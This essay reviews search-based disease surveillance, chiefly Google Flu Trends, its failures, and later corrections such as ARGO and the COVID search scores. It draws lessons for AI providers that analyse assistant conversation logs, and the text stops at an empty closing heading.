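# Lessons from search-based disease surveillance for monitoring society through AI conversation logs

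## Search logs, conversation logs and what each can show

Infodemiology is the study of how people seek and spread health information online, with the aim of learning about a population's health. Gunther Eysenbach, a health-informatics researcher in Toronto, coined the word in 2002 from "information" and "epidemiology". At first it referred mostly to the quality of what people could read. *Infodemics and infodemiology*, a short history of the field, gives his original definition, which covered "health information and misinformation" and guiding doctors and patients to better material. The term expanded to include search queries a few years later. Eysenbach (2009), in *Infodemiology and Infoveillance*, called the published material the supply side and the searching the demand side. Search-based disease surveillance grew out of the demand side, most famously in Google Flu Trends, which tried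 to estimate flu from searches.

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have since produced another large record of what people ask. The companies that run them (providers) keep logs of what users and assistants write to each other, along with metadata such as the time and the account. Some providers now analyse these logs to see how people use the product and to catch abuse. Anthropic, the provider of Claude, uses a system called Clio to summarise conversations and group similar ones together. The paper introducing it, *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), compares it to Google Trends, a public tool that shows how a search term's popularity changes over time. Researchers have been comparing searches with medical figures for about twenty years. Conversation logs are much newer, so the history of search-based surveillance is a sensible place to look for what might go wrong when using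 them.

### Why searches looked useful

Official flu figures are slow. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from a network of doctors on influenza-like illness (ILI), meaning fever with cough or sore throat, and publishes the share of patient visits due to ILI. The figure comes out one to two weeks late, and an outbreak can grow a good deal in that time.

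Search data are available within the day and cost almost nothing to collect. Searches are also unprompted, whereas survey respondents have to recall what they did, and they forget things or give answers that make them look good. Eysenbach argued that search behaviour is free of both problems.

Google did not share its search data with outsiders in those years, so Eysenbach bought an advertisement that appeared when people in Canada searched for flu-related words. Google's statistics for advertisers showed him how often people searched and clicked. These numbers tracked the following week's flu cases, so people seemed to search online about a week before they saw a doctor.

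The early work also showed two weaknesses in the method. Eysenbach had tried a similar method on SARS in 2003, and it did not seem sensitive enough to detect the outbreak. Queries are also often ambiguous, since someone who searches for "cold" may not have one. Clicks helped because opening a page on treating cold symptoms gives a little more evidence of why the person searched. In Eysenbach's data, clicks on the flu advertisement predicted flu better than searches did.

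### What a conversation log adds

If one extra click makes a query more informative, a whole conversation should add much more information. The table compares a typical query log, as Eysenbach described it, with a conversation log.

| | Search log | Conversation log |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wrote | A query, often a few words | Full messages, often with background |
| What happened next | The link the user clicked | The assistant's reply and the user's further turns |
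| What ties entries together | A cookie number or an IP address | The conversation and the account |
| Earlier history | Past queries under the same cookie | Past conversations, and sometimes a memory that the assistant draws on |

A parent who searches for "child fever 39" leaves only three words in the search log. The same parent might tell an assistant that the child is four, that the fever began on Tuesday, that a cousin has flu and that the clinic is shut until Monday. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) makes a similar point to advertisers, that people tell ChatGPT their goals, priorities and constraints. OpenAI was selling advertising and had good reason to exaggerate this, but its advertising system does depend on what people tell ChatGPT. The system picks advertisements using the current conversation and, in some countries and under some settings, context from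 the person's wider use of ChatGPT.

Search logs have no real counterpart to the assistant's replies. These replies show what the person was told, such as whether the assistant suggested seeing a doctor. They also influence what the person says next. If the assistant asks whether a child has a cough, more coughs will appear in the log, and a new version of the assistant that asks more questions will increase the number further. Search data has the advantage that nobody prompted the user, but in a conversation log this is clearly true only of the opening message. Eysenbach had proposed prompting users deliberately, by showing a short survey to people who searched for flu. An assistant's follow-up questions can collect some of the same information, but without a survey's fixed wording.

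More text does not always reveal more about the writer, because people also ask on behalf of relatives, do homework and write fiction. Tamkin and colleagues identified one group of conversations in which users had Claude run tabletop role-playing adventures. A message about a poisoned companion in such a conversation would be part of the game, not a report of a real poisoning.

ChatGPT is clearly used on a large scale, but the published figures are imprecise. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product at OpenAI, said in autumn 2026 that the service had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in two months. In the same interview, quoted in Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026), he put ChatGPT's "search-like queries" at roughly one-fifth of Google's volume. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*,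 OpenAI counts every question that triggers a web search, and it has not said which Google figure it used or for what period and region. An older outside estimate, from mid-2025 data, was about 12 percent. OpenAI has also acknowledged that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes, so a share of users may differ from the share of people.

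People's uses for assistants are also changing quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from OpenAI's data that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests. As writing fell from 34% to 21%, all other requests together rose from 66% to 79%. A health topic that kept the same share of those other requests would therefore appear to grow by about a fifth as a share of the total, even if illness had not increased. The users are changing as well. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* found that people over 35 were sending a growing share of messages in almost every country, and older people have different ailments.

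The two kinds of log are also starting to merge. Google has built a chatbot, AI Mode, into its search engine, and more than a billion people took it up almost overnight, according to *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?* (Battelle, 2026). Battelle describes typing longer and vaguer questions into Google as a result. A search log from late 2026 may therefore look less like the logs used in the early flu studies and more like a record of conversations.

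### From a condition to an action

Whichever log an analyst starts from, six steps lie between a person's situation and anything that somebody does about it:

1. Condition: a person has flu, say, or is planning a fraud.
2. Decision to type: the person raises it with a search engine or an assistant, or keeps quiet. For assistants, the disclosure rate is the share of people in a given condition who reveal it.
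3. Logged text: the company stores some version of what the person wrote.
4. Classification: software or a human reader sorts the text, for example into "has flu" and "does not".
5. Estimate: an analyst turns the counts into a statement about the world, such as the share of this week's doctor visits that are for ILI.
6. Action: a health agency moves vaccine, or a provider changes its product or closes an account.

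An estimate like the one in step 5 is a nowcast, an estimate of the current value of something before its official figure is available. Once the official figure arrives, the analyst checks the nowcast against it. The official figure then serves as the ground truth, meaning an independent measurement used to check an estimate.

How likely people with a symptom are to search for it can change a lot even when the symptom stays equally common. *Associations Between Online Search Trends and Outpatient Visits for Common Medical Symptoms* (Heumann and Steinhubl, 2025) compared US searches with US doctor visits from 2004 to 2019. Searches for "cough" roughly tripled, from about 15.7 million a year to 48.4 million, while visits for cough, adjusted for population, fell by 41.5%. Searches for sore throat also rose while visits fell. Searches for stomach pain rose almost sixfold, but visits barely changed.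 None of these symptoms should have become steadily more common over the period.

Searches about coughing may have risen while doctor visits fell because people found reassurance online and stayed at home, or because they could not afford a doctor and had nowhere else to ask. Heumann and Steinhubl consider both explanations, and their statistical tests gave only mixed support to the idea that searching itself reduced visits. In either case, an analyst who read the rise in searches as a rise in coughing would have been badly wrong, and one who read the fall in visits as a fall in coughing might also have been wrong, because doctor visits count only the people who seek care, not everyone who is ill. The ground truth can also have gaps. The US survey of office visits has no published data for 2017, because a change in collection methods made that year's figures hard to process.

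Classification brings errors of a more countable kind. Take 10,000 conversations (the numbers are invented) and suppose that in 500 of them the user has flu. A classifier flags 400 of those 500, and it also flags 190 of the other 9,500 by mistake. Three measures describe how well it did:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags: 400 of 500, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags by mistake: 190 of 9,500, or 2%.
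- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 400 of 590, or about 68%.

The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to mix up. Here almost a third of the flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is only 2%, because non-cases greatly outnumber cases and 2% of the non-cases is still a lot of conversations.

### Three uses and what would check them

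How much these errors matter depends on what the provider wants from the log. Providers have at least three aims, and a method that works well for one may be useless for another.

The use of conversation logs closest to flu surveillance is estimating population trends, meaning how common something is and whether it is growing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) does this in a limited way, using aggregated data to describe how people's use of ChatGPT has deepened and spread since launch. Because this is a claim about use of the product, OpenAI could check the sorting behind such figures by having people label a sample of messages by hand. A claim that flu is rising in Ohio would have to be checked against outside data, such as doctor visits, laboratory tests or a proper survey, because most people in Ohio are not in the log.

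A mediocre classifier can still be used to estimate trends if its error rates stay constant. In the invented example, the number of flagged conversations is always 200 plus 0.78 times the number of true cases. If flu conversations double from 500 to 1,000, flagged conversations rise from 590 to 980. The raw count understates the growth, but an analyst who knows the two error rates can calculate the true number of cases. The calculation gives the wrong result if the error rates change without the analyst noticing.

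Noticing new harms is a different task, because nobody can specify in advance what to count. Tamkin and colleagues describe using Clio to look for "unknown unknowns" around the launch of new capabilities and before major world events. This kind of search produces leads, such as an unexpected group of conversations about mixing two medicines. Staff can check a lead by looking at the conversations as far as the rules allow, then asking whether poison centres, hospitals or other providers are seeing the same thing. A false lead takes some staff time, which is usually acceptable.

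Misses are much harder to check, because measuring sensitivity requires a count of all true cases, and no such count exists for a harm that nobody has yet recognised. As a partial substitute, developers can test a system on artificial conversations whose topics are already known. Tamkin and colleagues generated almost 20,000 of these, and Clio put 94% of them in the right category. This is good evidence that Clio can sort ordinary subjects, but weaker evidence that it would detect a harm the test's designers had not thought of. Eysenbach's experience with SARS shows that a signal can be too faint to find even when the researcher knows what to look for.

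Finding individual misuse means making a claim about a particular account. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic found and banned a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to produce spam for search engines. Coordinated misuse like this can be visible only when an analyst looks at many conversations together. But to check the claim, the analyst has to examine each account's full history, its links to other accounts, and whatever its owner says in an appeal. No official figure will be published two weeks later to check the claim against, and people who misuse a service have good reason to hide it.

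Positive predictive value now matters far more than it did for flu. Of the 590 people flagged in the invented example, 190 were not cases. An analyst estimating a trend can subtract them from the total, but if the people flagged are banned or reported to the police, 190 of them will have been wrongly accused.

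## How Google Flu Trends worked and why its estimates failed

In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, a free website that estimated flu activity in the United States. The estimates were meant to match the CDC's ILI percentage and were ready within about a day. Eysenbach had chosen the flu-related words for his Canadian advertisement himself. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, instead had a computer search 50 million queries for those whose frequency had risen and fallen with flu in the past, regardless of what the words meant.

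### Choosing 45 queries out of 50 million

The team took five years of Google searches in the United States and counted how often people typed each of the 50 million most common queries, by week and state. A query was an exact string of words, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" had separate counts. The team then divided each count by the total number of searches in the same state and week to get a query share. Otherwise, growth in the use of Google would have looked like a rise in flu.

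Next they tested every query on its own against the ILI percentage in each of the CDC's nine surveillance regions. They measured the match by correlation, which is close to 1 when two series rise and fall together and close to 0 when their movements are unrelated. Each region had 128 usable weeks of data between September 2003 and March 2007. The team fitted a line to 96 of those weeks, checked it against the other 32, and repeated this until every week had been used once for checking. Four checks in nine regions gave 36 correlations for each query, which the team averaged into one score. By their count, they fitted 450 million models in total.

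To decide how many of the best queries to keep, the researchers added up the top-scoring queries in sets of different sizes and compared each total with ILI figures they had held back. The top 45 queries gave the best match. All of them had some visible link to flu. Eleven were about complications of flu, eight were about cold and flu remedies, and only four were terms for influenza itself.

### A model with one variable

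The 45 queries went into the final model as a single number, their combined share of all searches:

logit(P) = a + b × logit(Q) + error

P is the ILI share of doctor visits, Q is the combined query share, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The team estimated a single pair of constants, a and b, for all nine regions, using 128 weeks of data from each (1,152 data points).

At the small percentages involved, the formula turns a given proportional rise in flu searches into a roughly fixed proportional rise in estimated flu visits. If b is 1 and the current estimate is 2% of visits, doubling the share of flu searches raises the estimate to about 3.9%. The estimate rises by the same amount whichever of the 45 queries grew, and whether or not the people typing them were ill.

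The estimates had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the official figures on the data used to fit the model, ranging from 0.80 to 0.96 across the regions. The mean correlation was 0.97 on 42 later weeks, up to May 2008, that the team had not used to choose the queries or fit the model. The team also ran early versions live during the 2007–08 flu season and sent the results to the CDC every week. On 3 March 2008, their estimates indicated that flu in the mid-Atlantic states had already peaked, and the CDC's data later confirmed it.

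These are good results, and testing a model on data that wasn't used to build it is the right way to check it. But the test weeks came from one more ordinary winter, so they didn't test the model in unusual conditions.

### Flu searches and winter searches

The 55 queries ranked just below the cutoff were a warning, because 19 of them had nothing to do with flu, and those made up 56% of the group's search volume. One of the unrelated topics was high school basketball, whose season roughly coincides with flu season. The model's accuracy dropped steeply once the team added query number 81, "oscar nominations".

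An automatic cut-off excluded the basketball queries. Some later accounts say Google's engineers removed them by hand, but Ginsberg and colleagues report no such step. The team deliberately left the candidate queries unfiltered, partly because unrelated queries at the top would have been evidence that the method did not work. The top 45 included no unrelated queries, but the same procedure had also given high scores to queries about basketball and the Oscars.

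Statisticians call this problem overfitting: a model matches peculiarities of past data that will not recur. The 50 million candidate searches were compared with 1,152 data points that were far from independent. One week's flu resembles the last week's, and flu in one region resembles flu in neighboring regions, so the data amounted to four winters, each with a rise, a peak and a fall. If the points had been independent, luck alone would not have produced a close match, because the best of 50 million random series would have had a correlation with them of less than 0.2. With only 16 independent points, the best would typically have a correlation above 0.9. A search that becomes popular every December is much more likely to match flu data than a random series is.

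The team favoured queries that fitted the data in all nine regions, which made chance matches less likely. This did much less to exclude queries that tracked winter rather than flu, because winter arrives everywhere at about the same time. The CDC also published no ILI figures outside the flu season, so the fitting left those weeks out. A query that tracked cold weather could therefore pass the same tests as one that tracked flu.

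Queries that rise every winter can help estimate flu, because the time of year is a decent guide to flu in most years. Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, built a more accurate model with Google's Flu Trends team. The group of queries with the most influence on its 2012–13 estimates was again about basketball, centred on "nba injury report". Such queries distort the estimates when flu arrives at an unusual time, as it did in 2009.

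### The 2009 pandemic

A new strain of influenza, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread through the United States from April 2009, but Google's estimates barely changed in response. A team from Google and the CDC found in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) that the correlation between the estimates and the official figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 during the first wave, which the team dated from late March to the start of August. The correlation recovered to 0.92 in the second wave, but the estimates were still much too low. Over the whole pandemic period they fell short by an average of 1.4 percentage points, a large error for a figure that is often around 2%.

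People with flu seem to have searched for different things during the pandemic than before. Queries about complications, such as the misspelling "pnumonia", made up 42% of the original model's search volume, while queries containing the word "flu" made up only 2%. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the official figures during the pandemic, but searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well below the level those figures implied. Cook and colleagues suggest that the pandemic strain may have caused different complications, and that people may describe an illness differently in summer. The official figures may have shifted too, because worried people with mild symptoms were quicker to see a doctor in the first weeks.

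Google launched a revised model on 24 September 2009. It used about 160 queries instead of about 40, and only 11 appeared in both versions. Queries about flu symptoms made up 69% of the search volume, up from 8%. The revised model reached a correlation of 0.95 for the first wave, but Google had trained it on data up to mid-September, which included that wave, so the correlation doesn't show how well the model could estimate flu levels in new data.

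Researchers from New York City's health department and academia checked Google's estimates independently in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013). For both Google's and the official data, they estimated how much ILI to expect each week without an epidemic, then added up the ILI above that baseline. The table shows Google's total divided by the official total, so 1 means that Google got the size of the epidemic right.

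| | Spring 2009, original model | Spring 2009, revised model in hindsight | Autumn 2009, revised model | 2012–13, revised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 2.68 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 2.08 |
| New York City | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 2.96 |

The original model picked up 2–3% of the spring epidemic. Even in hindsight, the revised model picked up little more than a quarter of it in New York City, where the outbreak was most severe. The city comparison is somewhat unfair to Google because it uses emergency department visits, whereas Google had trained its models on data from the CDC's network of doctors and clinics. Still, ILI accounted for 14.3% of the city's emergency visits at the peak, while the original model estimated 1.4%. No plausible difference between hospitals and doctors' offices would explain a gap that large.

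Correlation hid much of this error. For the same spring wave, Olson and colleagues calculated that the original estimates explained 91% of the week-to-week variation in the national figures. Cook and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.29, which would mean about 8%. Part of the difference probably comes from two weeks around the start of May, which Cook's team left out because of the enormous media attention. Estimates can rise and fall at the right times but by far too little, so Olson and colleagues recommend also checking the start, peak and total size of an epidemic.

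The pandemic also struck younger people than seasonal flu usually does, which may have contributed to the errors. The search data contained no ages, so the errors cannot be calculated by age group.

### Two years of overestimates

The revised model made the opposite error and overestimated flu. In the week of 13 January 2013, the CDC reported that 4.52% of doctor visits were for ILI, while Google's estimate was 10.56%. *Google Disease Trends*, the company's own account by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, gives weekly figures that show the gap widening. The CDC's figure fell from 6.07% in the week of 23 December to 4.33% two weeks later, while Google's estimate rose from 7.90% to 10.11%.

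Google's team said they judged accuracy mainly by the start and peak of the season, and that the number of cases was usually secondary. The 2012–13 estimates also did poorly on those main measures. Olson and colleagues calculated that the estimates put the start of the national epidemic eight weeks too early and its peak three weeks too late.

Most of the press coverage treated that winter's error as a one-off. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues point out in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. The earlier errors had attracted less notice because there was less flu. In the first week of 2012, Google's estimate was only 1.13 percentage points above the CDC's figure of 1.74%, compared with a gap of 6.04 points in January 2013, but it was still about 65% too high.

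Google Flu Trends looks better when compared with the figures officials had at the time. The CDC's first figures are provisional because some doctors report late, but officials have to act on them. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) therefore compared Google's errors with those in the CDC's first release. Leaving out 2012–13, Google's mean squared error, which gives big misses more weight, was about two and a half times as large. The gap varied a lot by region. Google did about as well as the CDC's first release in the region that includes California, but its error was 7.6 times as large in the Southeast. By this comparison, Google's estimates look mediocre in ordinary seasons. In 2012–13, the season that made Google Flu Trends notorious, its error was about 33 times as large.

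### Was it the news?

Copeland and colleagues blamed the 2012–13 error on media coverage, which they thought had prompted healthy people to search for flu. This is plausible because New York State declared a public-health emergency in January 2013, as the estimates peaked, and the model could not distinguish worried searchers from sick ones. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned in 2009 that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates. Google had software to remove sudden spikes, but it was built for bursts of three to seven days, and the extra searches of 2012–13 lasted much longer.

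Lazer and colleagues doubted that news coverage explained the errors. They questioned whether coverage was heavier in 2012–13 than during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the 2009 pandemic, when the revised model had done relatively well. The data in Google's chart of news coverage appeared to begin only in 2010, too late to make that comparison. News coverage also doesn't explain why the estimates were already so far off in 2011–12.

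I would not put much weight on the comparison with earlier scares, however.

The revised model did well in those periods largely because Google had trained it on them. It went live only in late September 2009, so its estimates for the bird flu scare and the first months of the pandemic are all retrospective.

The US model was also out of date. Cook and colleagues had written that Google updated its models every year, but Copeland and colleagues acknowledged that Google had not updated the US model since 2009, because it seemed to be working. When they retrained the same kind of model on data up to 2012, its estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%. Regular updates would have removed some of the error, but well under half.

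The choice of queries also mattered. Lampos and colleagues rebuilt the original type of model from Google's search data and measured how much each query contributed. Over 21 weeks in the winter of 2011–12, when the rebuilt model's estimates were far too high, the query "rsv", the name of a different respiratory virus, supplied 24.5% of the signal, while "flu symptoms" supplied only 17.5%. The model added all its queries together, so a surge in searches about another disease directly raised the flu estimate. The method was clearly fragile, but "rsv" cannot fully explain the public failure, because the rebuilt model was not identical to the one on Google's website and its average error fell from 33.1% in 2011–12 to 9.5% in 2012–13.

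### Two diagnoses

Lazer and colleagues trace the errors to two causes, which they call "big data hubris" and "algorithm dynamics". The evidence for one is much better than the evidence for the other.

Big data hubris is the assumption that a huge data set can replace ordinary measurement, when it should add to it. Google's engineers calculated each new estimate without using the CDC's earlier reports or the time of year, and this left patterns in the errors. If an estimate was too high one week, the next was usually too high as well, and the errors also varied with the season. Anyone with the delayed CDC figures could have seen these patterns and corrected for part of them, as later models do by adding lagged official data. Lampos and colleagues found that a projection from two-week-old CDC figures alone had an average error of 14.3% in 2009–13, while their rebuilt version of Google's model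 had an average error of 20.4% over a period one season longer.

The modelling mistake is well established, but calling it "hubris" is mostly a guess about the attitude behind it. Ginsberg and colleagues wrote in 2009 that they had not designed the system to replace traditional surveillance, and Kandula and Shaman think that critics judged it against goals its developers never set.

Algorithm dynamics are changes in the data caused by the company altering its product or by users trying to influence the system. Google constantly changes its search engine. In June 2011 it announced that it was suggesting additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone who looked up a cough might then click through to a search about flu, which would raise the share of flu searches even if no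 more people were ill. The long run of overestimates began in August 2011, two months after the first announcement, which is consistent with this explanation. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, also rose and fell with Google's errors.

This evidence is circumstantial. Outsiders did not know whether the model included the affected searches, and they could not run the obvious test of comparing users who saw the new suggestions with users who did not. Google could have run that test, but its published explanation dealt only with news coverage. Product changes remain a plausible cause of the overestimates, and they could also distort estimates based on conversations with AI assistants, which companies change often too.

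There is no sign that anyone tried to manipulate Google Flu Trends, but publicity did change the data in one case. When the service opened in 2008, the *New York Times* printed a query used in the model, and Copeland and colleagues report that searches for it rose immediately.

### Secrecy and closure

Google gave that episode as its reason for keeping the query list secret. The concern was legitimate, because a public list would have invited curious or mischievous people to type the queries. But Olson and colleagues wrote that the secrecy made it difficult to identify what had gone wrong or suggest improvements. In October 2014, Lazer was still asking to see at least some of the search terms, according to *The New Thing in Google Flu Trends Is Traditional Data* (2014).

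The need to protect the list does not explain everything Google withheld. After the 2012–13 season, it began adjusting its estimates for news coverage, but it did not release the coverage data or explain how it had collected them. Some of the data it did publish were wrong. Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the revised 2009 model's estimates for earlier years contained the original model's results. For 20 September 2009, the file gave 1.458%, while Google's main page gave 4.254%. After getting no answer from Google, they worked out the mistake from an old copy of the website in the Internet Archive.

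The adjusted model was better, but its estimates were still too high in 23 of its first 31 weeks, and its estimate for the peak of the 2013–14 season was about 30% above the CDC's figure. For 2014–15, Google began adding CDC data to the US model during the season. Kandula and Shaman found no marked improvement in this final version.

Google closed the public website in August 2015. Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) announced that research institutions would get the search data to build their own models. The first recipients included Boston Children's Hospital and the CDC's influenza division. The company told reporters that the decision did not reflect any loss of confidence in the data's accuracy, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*.

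## How later search-based systems corrected the errors

Google Flu Trends performed badly on its own, but its estimates became useful once researchers combined them with official data. Lazer and colleagues showed this in 2014, while the website was still running, by comparing the mean absolute error of three ways of estimating the current ILI percentage. Google's estimates were off by an average of 0.486 percentage points. A projection from older CDC reports and the time of year was off by 0.311. A third model, which combined Google's estimates and recent errors with the CDC reports and the time of year, was off by 0.232.

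Old official data were more accurate than Google's up-to-date estimates, but adding Google's estimates to the official data still cut the error by a quarter. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports a similar gain from a constantly refitted model. Adding Google's estimates to past flu levels reduced the model's error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much past data was used to fit it.

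Kandula and Shaman later checked whether this kind of correction would have prevented the worst failures. They estimated each week's ILI from Google's figure for that week and the figures that Google and the CDC had already published for the three weeks before. The correction would have removed 89% of Google's mean squared error in 2012–13, when Google made its most notorious error, and 44% in the other seasons.

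### ARGO

These corrections all started from Google's finished estimate, which had already merged the search terms into one number. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, went back to the individual terms. ARGO stands for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data". An autoregression predicts a series from its own past values, and ARGO adds current searches to the past values:

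y(t) = μ + α₁y(t−1) + … + α₅₂y(t−52) + β₁X₁(t) + … + β₁₀₀X₁₀₀(t) + error

Here y(t) is the logit of the ILI share in week t, and X₁(t) to X₁₀₀(t) are the logarithms of the search frequencies of 100 terms that week. The α constants weight each of the past 52 official figures, so the model can use both last week's level and the level at the same time last year. The β constants weight each search term.

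The model has 153 constants, but Yang and colleagues fitted it to only 104 weeks of data at a time. With more constants than weeks, ordinary regression could fit the past perfectly in endless ways and would have no basis for choosing between them. They therefore chose the constants that made this total as small as possible:

sum of squared errors + λ × (|α₁| + … + |α₅₂| + |β₁| + … + |β₁₀₀|)

The second part is a penalty on large constants, and λ sets how strict it is. A search term keeps a non-zero constant only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Most terms do not, and ARGO used an average of 14 of the 100 each week. The list for the 2009 pandemic included "basketball standings" and "march vacation", and ARGO often set the constants for such terms to zero.

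Yang and colleagues refit their model every week, dropping the oldest week of the two-year window and adding the newest. This deals with drift, a change over time in the relation between what people type and the condition being estimated. If healthy people start searching for a term, its weight falls as new CDC figures come in.

The table gives the mean absolute error of ARGO and the models compared with it. Each number is the model's error divided by the error from repeating last week's CDC figure, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

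| | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2009 pandemic | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Google Flu Trends | 1.83 | 0.78 | 3.28 | 5.03 | 0.77 |
| Google Flu Trends plus the last three CDC figures | 0.89 | 0.57 | 1.31 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Last three CDC figures alone | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Over the whole period, repeating last week's figure gave an average error of 0.20 percentage points. ARGO's error was therefore about 0.13 points and Google's about 0.37. The pandemic column makes Google's model look more accurate than it was, because Google trained its revised model on part of that outbreak.

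The test was retrospective, although Yang and colleagues gave ARGO only the data available up to each week. They also ran it with the CDC's figures as first published, before revisions, and the results barely changed.

ARGO still made mistakes when flu activity was unusual. At the start of the 2009 outbreak its estimate was too low, because the official figures from earlier years pulled it towards the normal level for spring. By the following week, the refitting had shifted some weight from past figures to searches. In 2012–13, when searches surged, ARGO missed the peak by one week. Yang and colleagues also warn that a sudden change to the search engine would reduce ARGO's accuracy until the model adjusted.

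### Repeating last week's figure

The rule that Yang and colleagues used as a baseline, which repeats the CDC's most recent figure, is hard to beat. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared it with every estimate that Google Flu Trends published from March 2007 to August 2015. The rule had an average error of 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google. It was also closer than Google in most weeks in each of the ten US regions. With the CDC's first, unrevised figures, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42.

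The rule works because flu levels usually change little from one week to the next and press coverage does not affect its estimates. Its errors also cannot last long, since each new report replaces the last. A version that repeated the figure from a year earlier did far worse, with an average error of 0.73.

However, the comparison understates the benefit of speed. The CDC publishes each week's figure on the following Friday, so the rule of repeating the last figure can give an estimate for a week only when that week is nearly over. Google updated its estimate every day. The rule also misses every turning point, because it assumes that nothing has changed. Yang and colleagues found that the correlation between estimated and real week-to-week changes was 0.44 for repeating the last figure, 0.71 for Google Flu Trends and 0.76 for ARGO. A health agency that wants to know whether an epidemic has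 begun may care more about how well a method tracks these changes than about its average error.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues argue that simple rules can beat complex models when conditions change quickly. Two published replies accept that complex models should have to compete with simple ones, but question the broader claim. Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, object that the comparison included few rival methods and gave single numbers without uncertainty ranges. They favour averaging several models, which has worked well in flu forecasting competitions. Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, suggests that the rule may have done well because it adapts quickly, not because it is simple. This explanation fits the results of ARGO, a complicated model that adapts every week and beat the rule in every season tested.

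It is less clear how much of ARGO's advantage comes from the searches. Its average error was 30% lower than that of a model using only the last three CDC figures, but ARGO also used a full year of CDC figures. Adding Google's finished estimate to the three-figure model reduced the error by only 4%. The searches probably reduced ARGO's error by somewhere between 4% and 30%. ARGO's total advantage over repeating last week's figure was only about 0.07 percentage points, which is small for a number that is often around 2%.

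### COVID-19 and the effect of news

Search data should be more useful when official figures are poor, as they were in early 2020. But ARGO needs two years of official figures, and COVID-19 was too new to have them. In *Tracking COVID-19 using online search* (2021), Lampos, Majumder and colleagues therefore used medical knowledge to choose the search terms. They took 19 symptoms from a survey of 381 early patients in the UK and weighted searches for each symptom by the share of patients who had it. They added searches that named the disease or the virus, and combined everything into a daily score for each of eight countries.

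The obvious danger was that the score would measure fear rather than illness. *Learning from pandemics* (2021) shows that searches can follow media coverage more closely than they follow cases. In the United States during the 2009 pandemic, searches for "flu" correlated at 0.85 with media coverage and 0.27 with cases. In Spain in 2020, searches for "Covid-19" correlated at 0.44 with coverage and −0.03 with cases.

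In an earlier version of their paper, Lampos, Majumder and colleagues (2020) describe how they tried to remove the effect of news. Each day they made two forecasts of the search score. One used only the scores from the previous two days, and the other also used the share of news articles about COVID-19. If the news data made the forecast more accurate, they assumed that coverage was causing some of the searches, and they reduced the score accordingly:

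share of the score kept = forecast error with news ÷ forecast error without news

If the news data cut the error from 10 to 8, for example, the correction kept 80% of the score, and if the news data did not help, it kept the whole score. It then smoothed these shares over a week. The correction lowered the scores by an average of 16.4% in the two weeks on either side of the peak, and by 3.3% at other times.

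This is a rough method. A forecast that improves by 20% does not show that 20% of searches came from healthy people. News coverage also increases when more people fall ill, so the correction can remove some searches by people who have the disease.

The corrected scores matched confirmed cases best when Lampos and colleagues shifted the cases 16.7 days earlier, and matched deaths best when they shifted the deaths 22.1 days earlier. Lu and Reis (2021), in *Internet search patterns reveal clinical course of COVID-19 disease progression*, found similar leads of 18.5 days for cases and 22.2 days for deaths across 32 countries, without using the same model.

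Officials could not have counted on the average lead of 16.7 days. The researchers worked out the best shift for each country afterwards, when they could see both curves, and it varied from 6 days in Australia to 31 in Canada. The average leaves out South Africa, where the best shift was 53 days. Slow testing also explains part of the lead, because some countries tested people only after they had had symptoms for some time. The search scores were still at least a week ahead of a swabbing scheme run by family doctors in England, which gave a better picture of infection in the community.

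Searches were less impressive for forecasting deaths. Adding them to a model based on past deaths cut its error by about a third, but that model was weak to begin with. Simply repeating the latest figure was slightly more accurate than the search model 7 days ahead, with an error of 0.187 against 0.198 (adjusted for differences between countries), and slightly less accurate 14 days ahead, with an error of 0.266 against 0.253.

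Public Health England nevertheless found the scores useful and included them in its weekly COVID-19 reports. Only hospital patients could get tested at the time, so the official figures showed little about how the virus was spreading elsewhere. Officials read the scores alongside other data and expected changes to appear in searches first. They took a fall in the scores as an early sign that social distancing was working.

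### Google's new flu model

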